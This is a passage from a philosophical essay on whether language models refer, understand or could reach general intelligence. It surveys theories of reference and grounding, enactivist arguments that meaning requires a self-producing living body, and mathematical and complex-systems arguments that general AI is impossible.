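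Kripke's own explanation was historical. Peano's family gave him a name, other people picked it up from them, and each new speaker's use goes back through earlier speakers to Peano. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this explanation to machines in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). As Rhee explains, they argue that the strings in a model's training text are more than bare strings because they have a history of people using them to refer to things.

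On this account, a model refers to Peano only if its use of the name descends in the right way from a community's use. The model's use certainly descends from the community's somehow, because it would never produce the name if people hadn't written it, but it is harder to say whether it does so in the right way. A parrot that repeats "Peano" after its owner also got the name from someone who uses it, and few people would say that the parrot refers to a mathematician. Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name for the same person as those they learned it from. It isn't clear that a language model intends anything, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that the history of its words may be enough for them to refer.

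I think the parrot also shows what could be missing from a purely historical account, but

 the missing part need not be an intention. A parrot can't answer questions about Peano or correct somebody who confuses him with Dedekind, and a language model can do both. Rhee makes a related complaint, that a chain of use explains how a name stays connected to its bearer but not how a system selects what is relevant about him in a given context. Inherited reference also has no bearing on accuracy. A model could refer to Peano and get every fact about him wrong, just as a confused student can.

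### What a state was trained to do

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping explains why evolution kept hearts, so pumping is their function. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use this idea of function in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. As Rhee summarises their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing through some chain of causes and a process of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Neither condition requires direct contact with the thing, so a model needs no camera or limbs to meet them.

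Suppose a pattern of activity occurs in a model whenever a text is about Peano. The pattern carries information about him, because what he did influenced what people wrote, but it is less obvious that carrying this information is its function. Training on text keeps whatever helps to predict the next token, so the pattern's function may only be to track which words tend to follow "Peano". Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely largely on later training with human feedback to explain how a pattern could acquire the function of carrying information about the world. If raters reward a model for stating correctly where Peano taught, training strengthens the pattern partly because it fits a fact about Peano.

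But raters can only reward answers they believe. If they all think Peano discovered the axioms first, they will reward the model for saying so, and the pattern's function looks more like winning approval than tracking Peano. Automatic checks avoid this problem where they are available. A proof checker, for example, will reject a faulty derivation from Peano's axioms whatever anybody believes.

The account also fits awkwardly with functionalism. If a computer's memory filled by accident with the same weights as a trained model, the copy would answer every question as the model does, but its states would refer to nothing because nothing had selected them. Reference of this kind depends on the past as well as on present organisation, and it makes no difference to how the two perform.

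### Interpretation and the giant lookup table

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs, whatever its history or inner workings, if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. For example, someone who assumes that a chatbot believes Peano died in 1932, and that it wants to answer accurately, can predict that it will say Peano could not have read Turing's 1950 paper. This prediction takes a second and will very probably be right, whereas working out the reply by hand from the chatbot's weights would take thousands of years.

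Such predictions sometimes fail, and critics conclude that the beliefs were never there. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*, and argue that each failure needs its own explanation. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may have received the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without separate letters, so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People have predictable lapses too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Nobody infers from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

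In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that raises a harder problem for Dennett. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and looks up what to say next. It would be as predictable as a person who knew about Peano, but it would do no thinking. Nobody could build it, because a table with an entry for every ten-word sequence would already need about as many entries as there are atoms in the Earth. Even so, if the machine has no beliefs, then having beliefs takes more than behaving predictably.

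Ma and Kanai exclude lookup tables by requiring a system's internal variables to constrain one another, so that changing one alters how the others develop. Language models are at least not lookup tables. Rhee cites research that found patterns inside them associated with particular entities and facts, and argues that these patterns help cause what the models write. Adding a requirement about inner workings brings Dennett's condition closer to Piantadosi and Hill's, because both then depend on how the system's states relate to one another.

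### Whether understanding "red" requires seeing it

"Peano" is an easier word than "red" for a text-trained model because people also learn "Peano" from text. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the claim that thought requires senses, which critics often use to argue that language models, having none, don't think. He argues that there could in principle be "pure thinkers", beings that think without being able to sense anything. Such a being could think about itself, do mathematics and form hypotheses about an external world.

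Chalmers accepts that the thought of a thinker without senses would have significant limits. It could not fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle, though it might understand them in part. On this view, a text-only model could understand Peano's axioms as well as anybody does, but no amount of reading would complete its understanding of "red". He also notes that the lack of senses is a matter of degree, since text is a kind of input and many current models accept images.

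His argument removes an obstacle to machine understanding but doesn't show that any machine understands anything, and he says he doesn't argue directly for that. A pure thinker is possible in principle if nothing in the idea of thought rules it out. Whether training a network on text produces one is a separate question.

### Whole minds or borrowed meanings

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that advanced language models have understanding, beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. They set consciousness aside and call their method evidential rather than functionalist. They start from ordinary descriptions of what chatbots do, without first choosing a theory of mind. For example, a chatbot asked where Peano taught answers that he taught in Turin. On their view, answering a question is evidence of knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting involves intention,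 so a few such observations support attributing a whole set of mental states.

A sceptic will object to the claim that a chatbot "answers" questions. If answering means only producing the right words, it doesn't imply knowledge, because a railway departures board does that without knowing anything. If it means telling somebody something, the sceptic will deny that the chatbot does it. Cappelen and Dever reply that people mean such descriptions literally, and that sceptics need a reason to reinterpret them. They also point out that some people lack many of the things models supposedly lack, and nobody would call those people mindless.

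Their reply is more convincing against a sceptic who names one missing ingredient than against one who asks for evidence beyond the conversation. Grzankowski and colleagues are more cautious. They think people's habit of ascribing mental states to chatbots gives some reason to accept that chatbots have states such as knowledge and belief, unless other evidence counts against this. They recommend much more caution about consciousness, which has stricter requirements.

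Floridi and colleagues reject this way of describing models. They hold that models get round the grounding problem by taking their content from people. In their diagram, a model processes a prompt through its trained weights and produces an output, which a user then interprets as a claim about the world.

Their framework is useful for working out what a borrower of knowledge can safely say. Suppose that two users type "When did Peano publish his famous result?" One has in mind the axioms, which he published in 1889, and the other a curve that fills a whole square, which he published in 1890. The model receives the same prompt from both. If H is the set of situations that could lead to this prompt, the safe answers are those in

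⋂ P_human(h), for all h in H,

which are the claims that reliable content supports for every such user. "In the late nineteenth century" belongs to this set, but "1889" doesn't. The framework also separates falsehood from hallucination. If all the reliable sources credited Peano with discovering the axioms first, a model that repeated the claim would not be hallucinating by this definition, although the claim would be false.

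However, the framework can't refute the theories of inherited reference or trained function, because it assumes that an output gets its content when a user interprets it. Mandelkern and Linzen, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, deny this. A person's use of a name like "Peano" is also connected to Peano through text. A historian has the advantage of having watched people teach and publish, and can check documents in Turin, but the historian's "Peano" refers to Peano before any such visit, and that reference is also borrowed. The two sides largely agree on the causal origins of a model's words, but disagree about whether borrowed meaning is the model's own. Both should expect a text-trained model to do worst on subjects where nobody has written anything reliable.

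### Whether a rock runs a program

All the functionalist accounts assume that there is a fact about which program a computer runs. Putnam, who had given up his earlier view, attacked this assumption in 1988. He argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a finite table of states). Shagrir notes that Searle made a somewhat similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor.

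To illustrate Putnam's method, suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over the same period, a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. A similar definition would work for a longer sequence, including the one a computer goes through while it discusses Peano. If running the right program were enough for understanding, the rock would understand Peano too.

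Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementing an automaton is much harder than this. The system must also be disposed to go through the right states if it starts in a different state or receives a different input. The ticket machine meets this requirement, since in state B it issues a ticket if a coin arrives and waits if none does. Putnam's definition covers only what the rock actually did, not how it would respond to a coin. A difficulty remains, according to Shagrir, because one system may implement several automata at once and so might have several minds. That would be strange, but much less so than a rock that understands everything.

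In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited period, any open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. He thought that what a system would have done in other circumstances can't affect what it feels now. This is somewhat plausible for feelings but has very little plausibility for understanding as competence, because having an ability is largely a matter of what one would do in other circumstances. Someone can match a rock's states to a conversation about Peano only once they have a record of it, and the rock can't answer a further question.

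Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, revived the objection in 2026. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he presents the argument as his own view, not his employer's. He accepts that a transistor settles at a stable voltage, but says somebody has to decide that a range of voltages counts as the symbol "1". He calls this person the mapmaker. The same sequence of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards, or a series of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading.

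Lerchner argues that a mapmaker, the agent who assigns symbols to concepts, must already have experiences. On his account, people form the concept "red" by finding what many experiences of red have in common, and then assign symbols to it. A program that groups similar images finds only a cluster of data points. Lerchner concludes that computation depends on consciousness, so no computation could produce it. He adds that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch the same way if the symbol assigned to that voltage stood for nothing.

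Ma and Kanai reply that this argument confuses the label with the mechanism. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate and changes what the circuit does next is a fact about the circuit. They accept that scientists must choose where a system begins and ends and which variables to describe, but such a choice can be wrong. Researchers who divide a circuit into the wrong parts will wrongly predict what happens when they change one of them. Relabelling can't fail in this way because it makes no predictions. Lerchner's melody is a single sequence of voltages, whereas a working mechanism can go through many different sequences, depending on what happens to it.

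Bishop and Nasuto are not persuaded, arguing that if a brain and a computer can share a computation, the computation must be an abstract type, and somebody has to decide which physical systems belong to it. But people also have to draw the boundaries of "wing", an abstract type that includes the wings of birds, bats and aircraft despite their different materials. It doesn't follow that whether something can fly depends on an observer. Ma and Kanai's reply seems adequate for the claim that computers really have a causal organisation, though they don't claim that this organisation is enough for consciousness.

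The dispute matters less for general AI than its tone suggests. Lerchner thinks engineers may develop highly capable general AI, which he describes as a sophisticated tool without experience. He even accepts that a robot with sensors solves the part of the grounding problem that concerns reference, and denies only that the robot's symbols would mean anything to it.

### Body and surroundings as part of the role

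Functionalists can include things outside the brain or computer in their account of meaning. Philosophers distinguish "short-arm" roles, which end where signals enter and leave the system, from "long-arm" roles, which extend to things in the world. The long-arm role of "red" includes the ripe tomatoes that cause someone to think of red and the picking that follows. Ma and Kanai allow for long-arm roles, saying that causal relations to the environment pose no problem for their view as long as those relations don't depend on an interpreter's stipulation.

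A functionalist who accepts long-arm roles can agree with much of what the embodied critics say. A model trained only on text has part of the role of "red", and a robot that picks ripe tomatoes by their colour has more of it. The functionalist can treat Dreyfus's demand for something like a human body as a demand for a larger table, with entries for balance, fatigue and the reach of an arm. The table can also include needs. A shortage of energy makes an animal hungry, and hunger makes it look for food and lose interest in other things. A robot's low battery could have similar effects.

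If meaning depends on this wider role, good conversation is no longer enough to show that a machine understands a word like "red", because conversation displays only part of the role. The neuron-replacement argument also now requires the silicon brain to be in a body that connects it to the world in the usual way. Functionalists who accept these consequences have little disagreement with many embodied critics about competence. Both would expect a text-only system to have gaps in skills that require hands and eyes, and both could accept that a capable robot is possible.

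Functionalists and enactivists still disagree about whether a low battery can matter to a robot. Functionalists say it does if it changes enough of what the robot notices, prefers and does. Enactivists reply that an engineer could have connected the low-battery signal to anything, and that only a being that keeps itself alive has something to lose.

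## The argument that only living agents make sense of things

Enactivists think that meaning began with life, long before there were brains or words. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo did much to develop their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A living thing must keep producing itself.
2. It can fail, and if it fails it stops existing.
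3. So some things are good for it and others are bad.
4. So its surroundings have a significance for it that they don't have in themselves.

Enactivists usually add that a machine that doesn't have to produce itself has nothing at stake, so nothing can be significant for it.

### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The first step rests on the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela and Humberto Maturana introduced in the 1970s. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use Varela's later definition, in which an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and those components regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit. In a single cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

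The second step is about precariousness. A cell's parts constantly break down, so the cell falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding them.

Precariousness alone gives a cell a crude standard, by which anything short of death is equally acceptable. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. Suppose a cell has 30 units of energy, is losing 2 a minute, and will die if it falls below 20, so it has five minutes left. A merely robust cell would carry on unchanged until it died, whereas an adaptive cell registers that it is approaching the limit and acts to slow or reverse the loss. Events can then be better or worse for it by degrees.

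Enactivists use "sense-making" to mean responding to things according to what they mean for one's own continued existence. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration of sugar has risen over the last few seconds, it delays the next tumble, so on average it moves towards the sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium can digest it, and a chemist could describe the molecule completely without mentioning food. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use a similar example and stress that the bacterium neither intends nor is aware of anything. The bacterium can also go wrong, since moving to where the sugar is most concentrated may not lead it to a meal.

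### Why sensors and motors are not enough

Harnad hoped to ground a machine's symbols by giving it senses and limbs. Froese and Ziemke agree that a machine needs to sense and act, but they argue that these abilities alone don't make a goal the machine's own. They rely on the philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger, who compared animals with a torpedo that detects a ship and steers towards it. The torpedo still exists when it is switched off, but an organism exists only as long as it stays active, so its activity matters to it.

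An engineer might try to supply the missing concern by adding needs. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs, which stand for hunger and thirst and change what it does. They answer that the inputs only complicate the connection between its sensors and motors, and that an observer who says it wants to drink is speaking metaphorically. In another example, a robot succeeds if it keeps moving around a table without falling off. If the experimenter adds a rule that it must stay on one side, a robot that crosses the middle has failed, but only by the experimenter's standard. This is a fair point about the arbitrary rule but less convincing about the edge of the table, since a fall could wreck the robot whatever the experimenter had decided.

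Froese and Ziemke's requirement is in one way easier to meet than Dreyfus's. He asked for a model of a body very much like ours, whereas they look for conditions that even the simplest organisms satisfy. Because their aim is to explain natural minds, they also accept that the lack of such conditions may not matter to engineers.

### Testing the links

The first two links hold for cells, with some qualifications. Bacterial spores can lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism and then revive, so a living thing need not always be active. Froese and Ziemke also note that biologists still disagree about whether a many-celled animal is autopoietic as a whole.

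The third link is weaker. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, and it goes out if this fails, but hardly anyone thinks a draught is bad for a flame in the way that poison is bad for a cat. Jaeger and colleagues point out that flames don't manufacture their own parts, but it isn't obvious why doing so should make the end of a process bad for the process itself. *Living systems* makes a related objection by comparing enactivism with the original theory of autopoiesis. Both start from the observation that organisms and their environments continually affect each other, which, according to the paper, doesn't justify the enactivists' talk of purposes.

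Even if survival gave creatures their first values, it doesn't explain most of what people care about. A mathematician may skip lunch to finish a proof, and a parent may die to save a child. Froese and Ziemke partly allow for this. They say self-production and adaptivity are necessary but not sufficient for having a perspective of one's own, and they expect to add further conditions.

The claim about machines doesn't follow from the four steps. At most, they show that self-production is one source of significance, and there might be others. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that logic doesn't require their view that meaning rests on a precarious metabolism. They suggest judging the view by how coherent a theory it makes possible, which is reasonable for a theory of life but weak support for a limit on what machines can do.

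### Building a machine that can fail

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger maintains its own energy supply, but it wouldn't meet Froese and Ziemke's conditions for sense-making. If it runs out of power, it is still the same vacuum cleaner and will work again when somebody plugs it in.

A more ambitious robot design might satisfy them. Varela's general definition of autonomy requires processes that depend on one another for their existence and together form a distinct unit. It doesn't mention cells, and he applied it to the immune system and even to social systems. A colony of machines could meet this definition if it mined metal, made all its own parts and would rust away once it stopped doing so.

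Philippe Wyder and colleagues took a small step in this direction in *Robot Metabolism* (2025). They built robots out of bar-shaped modules that join at the ends with magnets. One robot picked up a spare module, used it like a walking stick, and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots could grow and replace parts, but only with modules that people had made.

Jaeger and colleagues deny that any machine is a true agent, but they define machines as physical implementations of algorithms. It isn't clear that a colony which built and rebuilt itself would be only an implementation of an algorithm, even if each member ran a program. Froese and Ziemke's version of the argument gives even less support to the impossibility claim, because it amounts to a very demanding specification for a machine. They call the requirement that the machine produce itself the "hard problem" of enactive AI.

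### Realising what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about computation. They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and large worlds, where hardly any is. A chess program operates in a small world of 64 squares and fixed rules, while a bacterium lives in a large one, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and new situations keep arising. An organism has to turn a vague predicament into a definite problem before it can follow any rule for solving it. Jaeger and colleagues call this step relevance realisation.

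They argue that no algorithm could fully carry out relevance realisation. Like Fodor, they think nobody can say in advance what might matter in a situation. The things that matter in different situations have no property in common, just as no single trait makes an animal fit in every environment. And a program that searched for the right way to frame its problem would face a regress like the one Dreyfus found in Minsky's frames. They conclude that relevance realisation is the act of formalising, and so cannot take place wholly within a formal system. They also appeal to mathematical arguments that no computation can completely capture a living organism.

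A mechanism that nobody wrote as a rule can end that regress. Jaeger and colleagues reply that designers still supply a network's frame indirectly, even when it learns from unlabelled data. But a bacterium also gets its frame from elsewhere. By their account, it has few courses of action and very little flexibility, and it can tell food from poison because of trial and error over countless generations of ancestors. A network's weights also come from a long process of correction. If inherited habits amount to relevance realisation in a bacterium, it is hard to see why learned habits could not in a network. The remaining difference is that the bacterium's goal is its own.

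That difference may have little to do with ability. Jaeger and colleagues write that a being which truly wants nothing cannot realise what is relevant *for it*, which is nearly true by definition. But general AI would mostly have to work out what is relevant for people. A vet can tell what is bad for a sheep without sharing the sheep's needs. An enactivist can answer that the vet has needs too and learned about harm partly by having them. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether a learner without needs could get the same knowledge from records of sheep.

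Jaeger and colleagues also accept that algorithms can mimic or approximate relevance realisation. They don't say how good the approximation can become, and a close enough approximation would be sufficient for general AI. They extend their conclusion to consciousness, but the argument about ability doesn't depend on that.

### What steers the bacterium

Research on bacteria offers some evidence on whether having stakes explains ability. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. In these cases the steering depends on which molecules bind to the cell's receptors, whether or not they benefit the cell. Natural selection explains why the receptors usually steer the cell towards food, since bacteria whose receptors steered them badly left fewer descendants.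 Stakes therefore explain why the mechanism exists, though the cell's present needs do little to explain how it works.

Other bacteria do steer partly by their own metabolism, and they are a better example for enactivists. Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo modelled a simple cell of this kind in 2010. If whatever helps its metabolism also delays its next tumble, such a cell can pursue a food that none of its ancestors met. Connecting behaviour to need in this way is a real advantage in new situations, but the advantage comes from a signal that tracks the need, and an engineer can build one. The simulated cell followed such a signal even though it was a program and nothing in it could die.

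### Language models and the empty glove

In a later paper, *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that language models succeed because human language is full of patterns. When people use language to act, feel and think together, they leave phrases and sequences behind in text, and a model recombines these like cuttings in a collage. They also compare language to a glove shaped by the living hands that have worn it. In a language model, the glove is moved by electronics, with no hand inside.

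Durt and colleagues apply this to LaMDA, a Google language model that told an engineer in 2022 that it had a deep fear of being shut down. In their view, it was repeating a science fiction cliché. The computer HAL pleads similarly in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They add that a machine cannot literally die and can only break or stay switched off. The model would probably repeat the cliché whether or not it feared anything, which is a good reason not to treat such a statement as a report of fear.

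Durt and colleagues are much less sceptical about what AI can do. They say that practical advances have made at least some of the classic objections to AI obsolete. They write that models seem to know, in a pragmatic sense of "know", which facts are relevant in many situations, and they see no reason to doubt that this will improve. This is a large concession from a group that includes a leading enactivist, because it separates what a system can do from whether it has a perspective.

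Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann are stricter in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They argue that text is only a record of language, and that language itself is something people do together, with bodies and with something at risk. Models lack embodiment, participation and precariousness, so on this account they don't use language at all. Their example is "algospeak", the substitute words, such as "unalive" for "kill", that people invent to get past moderation software when they might otherwise lose their audience or livelihood.

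The example shows how stakes can change language, but not that stakes are required. A model can learn "unalive" once people use it, and a model that lost reward whenever a filter caught a banned word might well invent substitutes too. Birhane and McGann could reply that the model still wouldn't be taking part in anything. That may be true, but an employer who needed text written would have no reason to care.

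### Caring and judgment

The philosopher John Haugeland had put the complaint more bluntly in a 1979 essay, which the Topos Institute (2025) quotes: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He thought that only someone who cares about their own life as a whole can follow the guilt, folly or self-respect in ordinary stories, an argument that doesn't rest on metabolism. He therefore expected machines that don't care to fail at understanding texts. Current language models can explain, often subtly, why a character feels guilty, so caring no longer seems necessary for answering questions about people who care.

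Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea more carefully in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which is deliberate thought by someone committed to getting the world itself right. Suppose a program reading X-rays labels a smudge on the equipment as a tumour. The program has reckoned correctly from the image it received. A radiologist with judgment cares whether the patient has a tumour, so they may suspect the image and clean the equipment.

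Smith's distinction implies that a system that only reckons will fail to notice when its categories don't fit the case. But a program might learn to treat an odd image as unreliable and request a second one, because doing so reduces its errors. We would have to test whether it would also do this with a fault unlike any in its training. If it did so reliably, Smith could still deny that it cared about the patient, but he would have to either give up the claim that judgment requires caring or define judgment by something other than what it achieves.

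### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, treat staying alive as just another difficult goal. They argue that living things need intelligence to survive because the physical world is complex and keeps changing, and that a complex enough digital world could require intelligence too. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as whatever gives symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols. An agent, in their definition, is anything that continuously senses and acts in an environment, which may be digital.

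They take an agent to be intelligent if it has four properties, and they argue that none of the four requires a body:

| Property | Requires grounding? | How an agent without a body could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes | Something outside its symbols makes some states better than others |
| Prediction | No | It learns statistical patterns |
| Understanding of causes | Yes | It acts in a consistent digital environment and receives feedback |
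| Learning from experience | Yes | It uses trial and error, with feedback on which states are better |

Their example is a language model that browses the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. A person sets its goals and carries out its instructions, for example when a website blocks bots. If the person tells it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline, it might sell code fixes, compare what each kind of work earns and do more of what earns the most.

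The argument is better at showing that intelligence doesn't need a body than at showing that it needs grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence and an agent without a body can have them all, then a body isn't necessary. But to show that grounding is necessary, Ma and Narayanan would also have to show that nothing could be intelligent without the properties that depend on grounding. They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, and they concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn how physical objects behave.

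An enactivist can answer that this definition of embodiment is too broad. A parked car has spatial presence in the physical world, but nobody thinks it makes sense of anything. Enactivists require a body that has to keep itself in existence. Survival also differs from other goals, because a bacterium that stops maintaining itself soon ceases to exist, whereas a chess program still exists if it no longer plays to win. Finally, somebody else chooses the money-making agent's goals, so by Froese and Ziemke's standard they are not its own.

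Ma and Narayanan can accept most of this. They write that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could still be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what counts as "intelligence", unless enactivists also predict that the uncaring algorithm will perform worse.

Their example suggests a way to test that prediction. In a footnote they assume that computing power and energy cost the agent practically nothing, so it has nothing to lose. Researchers could run one copy of the agent under that assumption and make another pay for its own server, deleting it permanently if its money ran out. Both copies would need the same running record of income and costs; otherwise the second would have better information as well as higher stakes. If the second copy coped better with unexpected events, that would be some evidence that stakes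 improve ability. If both coped equally well, the result would be less decisive, because an enactivist could say that a program paying rent still doesn't produce itself.

### What would count against the view

If a system with nothing to lose could handle a broad range of tasks in new situations, that would be strong evidence that ability doesn't depend on being alive. The tasks would have to be varied, since a chess program already beats people at one task without caring about anything. The situations would have to differ from those in the system's training, and the system would have to work out for itself which facts mattered. It could still be true that only living things have a perspective of their own, but that would then have no bearing on whether general AI arrives.

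Enactivists differ in how far they risk this kind of refutation. Froese and Ziemke mostly avoid it by leaving engineering aside. Jaeger and colleagues hold that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that their rules don't already encode, "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" would let them explain away any success by saying that the solution must have been somewhere in the training. To make the claim testable, they would have to name some problems that no algorithm could solve, and do so before anyone had built a system to try them.

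## Mathematical arguments that general AI is impossible

Mathematicians have identified problems that no algorithm can solve. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This doesn't count against general AI, because people can't do it either. People can see that certain simple programs will run for ever, but other programs can detect that too. A limit on computers counts against general AI only if people don't share it, or if it prevents engineers from building something that works as well as a person.

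The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989) argued that people do escape one such limit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see that G is true whichever system F is, so no such system can match them. But Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person also has to know that F is consistent. If F matches everything the person could ever prove, they would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and it is doubtful that anyone can. Gottlob Frege, for example, trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction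 from them in 1902. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also doubts that people can always recognise G as true, and adds that getting by in a complicated world may not require it.

### Two arguments from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that nobody will ever build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow. They think Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, but they base their argument on the mathematics of complex systems instead of on logic or Heidegger. They argue that engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the brain and nervous system in software. That would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do, and in their view no such model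 is possible for a system that complex.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics. Their point is that nobody can use those laws to calculate what a brain will do. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that, on their account, put a system out of reach:

- It gains, loses and changes parts.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways.
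- Several physical forces act at once.
- Averages over its possible states don't reveal its path.
- An outside supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- Its boundary with its surroundings shifts.
- It is chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later.

A small group of bodies moving under gravity has few of these features. Their equations usually have no exact solution, but NASA can approximate solutions well enough to hit an asteroid 160 metres wide from 7 million miles away. By contrast, no one can forecast whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now.

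Landgrebe and Smith call a model "adequate and synoptic" if people could use it to build or imitate the system, and if its errors are too small to matter for the purpose. "Reliable model" will do as a shorter name. Simon reconstructs two arguments from the book and an earlier paper. The coping argument is:

1. Some complex systems have no reliable computational model.
2. People cope.
3. If our brains are computers, people cope if and only if they have reliable computational models of some of these systems in their surroundings.
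4. So our brains are not computers.

The emulation argument starts from the same premise about complex systems:

1. Some complex systems have no reliable computational model.
2. Our brains are among these systems.
3. If our brains have no reliable model, nobody can emulate them on a computer faithfully enough.
4. If nobody can emulate them that faithfully, our brains are not computers.
5. So our brains are not computers.

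Simon uses "our brains are computers" as shorthand for the claim that computations in the brain explain human-level intelligence. For the sake of argument, he grants that some systems, including our brains, have no reliable model, and he attacks the other premises.

### Coping without a forecast

To "cope" could mean to do as well as someone who had reliable models of the weather, the stock market and other people. Simon argues that people don't cope in this sense. They don't know whether it will rain on holiday, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men by mistake.

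If "cope" means only getting by as well as people do, then people cope, but it no longer follows that a computer would need reliable models to do the same. People get by with rules of thumb and rough statistics, and computers can use those too.

Some machines also control things they can't predict. The governor on a steam engine has two weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. This keeps the speed fairly steady under changing loads without forecasting them. Critics of computational theories of mind often use the governor as an example of intelligent control without computation. But Simon points out that it is a simple, predictable device by Landgrebe and Smith's standard, and a program connected to a speed sensor and a valve could do the same job.

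Conversation is a better test, since Landgrebe and Smith devote a chapter to why machines will not master human language. Nobody has a mathematical model that predicts where a conversation will go, but chatbots still hold long conversations on almost any subject, because at each turn they only have to give a sensible reply to what the user has just written. This shows that a machine can take part in a conversation without a reliable model of it, though not that the machine has mastered language.

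Simon's reply doesn't show that computation is enough for everything people do. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that people also handle changes when past statistics don't help, such as in the first weeks of an epidemic. They would need to show that people handle such changes well, and in a way no program could. Simon finds it very hard to name an intellectual ability that people have and no program could have.

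### Forecasting one path and generating another

The emulation argument relies on the difference between predicting a thing and making another of the same kind. In his 2023 review, Simon uses the example of a hurricane. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves like a hurricane.

A much simpler system shows how far apart the two tasks can be. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Two runs that start one millionth apart go as follows:

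| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

On average, each step roughly doubles a small gap, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. Somebody who knows the starting value to only six decimal places therefore can't forecast the twentieth value. With sixteen decimal places, the forecast fails after about fifty steps. But anyone with a pocket calculator can produce a new sequence that behaves the same way. From nearly every starting value, about a fifth of the numbers in a long run are below 0.1 and another fifth are above 0.9.

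This system is chaotic, but it lacks most of the other features on Landgrebe and Smith's list. Its rule never changes, and its long-run proportions are the same from nearly every starting point, whereas Landgrebe and Smith hold that complex systems have no such dependable averages. So the example shows only that being unable to predict a system's course is no evidence that a computer can't produce a similar one, not that anyone can generate a new mind as easily as a new sequence.

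Simon uses the same distinction against the emulation argument. He grants that emulating a brain may be impossible if it means copying one person so exactly that the copy makes every choice that person would, but it doesn't follow that the person's brain is not a computer. Artificial neural networks are a clear counterexample. They certainly compute, yet nobody can predict everything a network will do without its exact weights, since one slightly stronger connection could tip an early decision and change everything after it.

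If emulation means building another system with human-level intelligence, an unpredictable brain is no obstacle, because the new system can make different choices. Simon compares such a system to the SP-1200, a drum machine that musicians made music with even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

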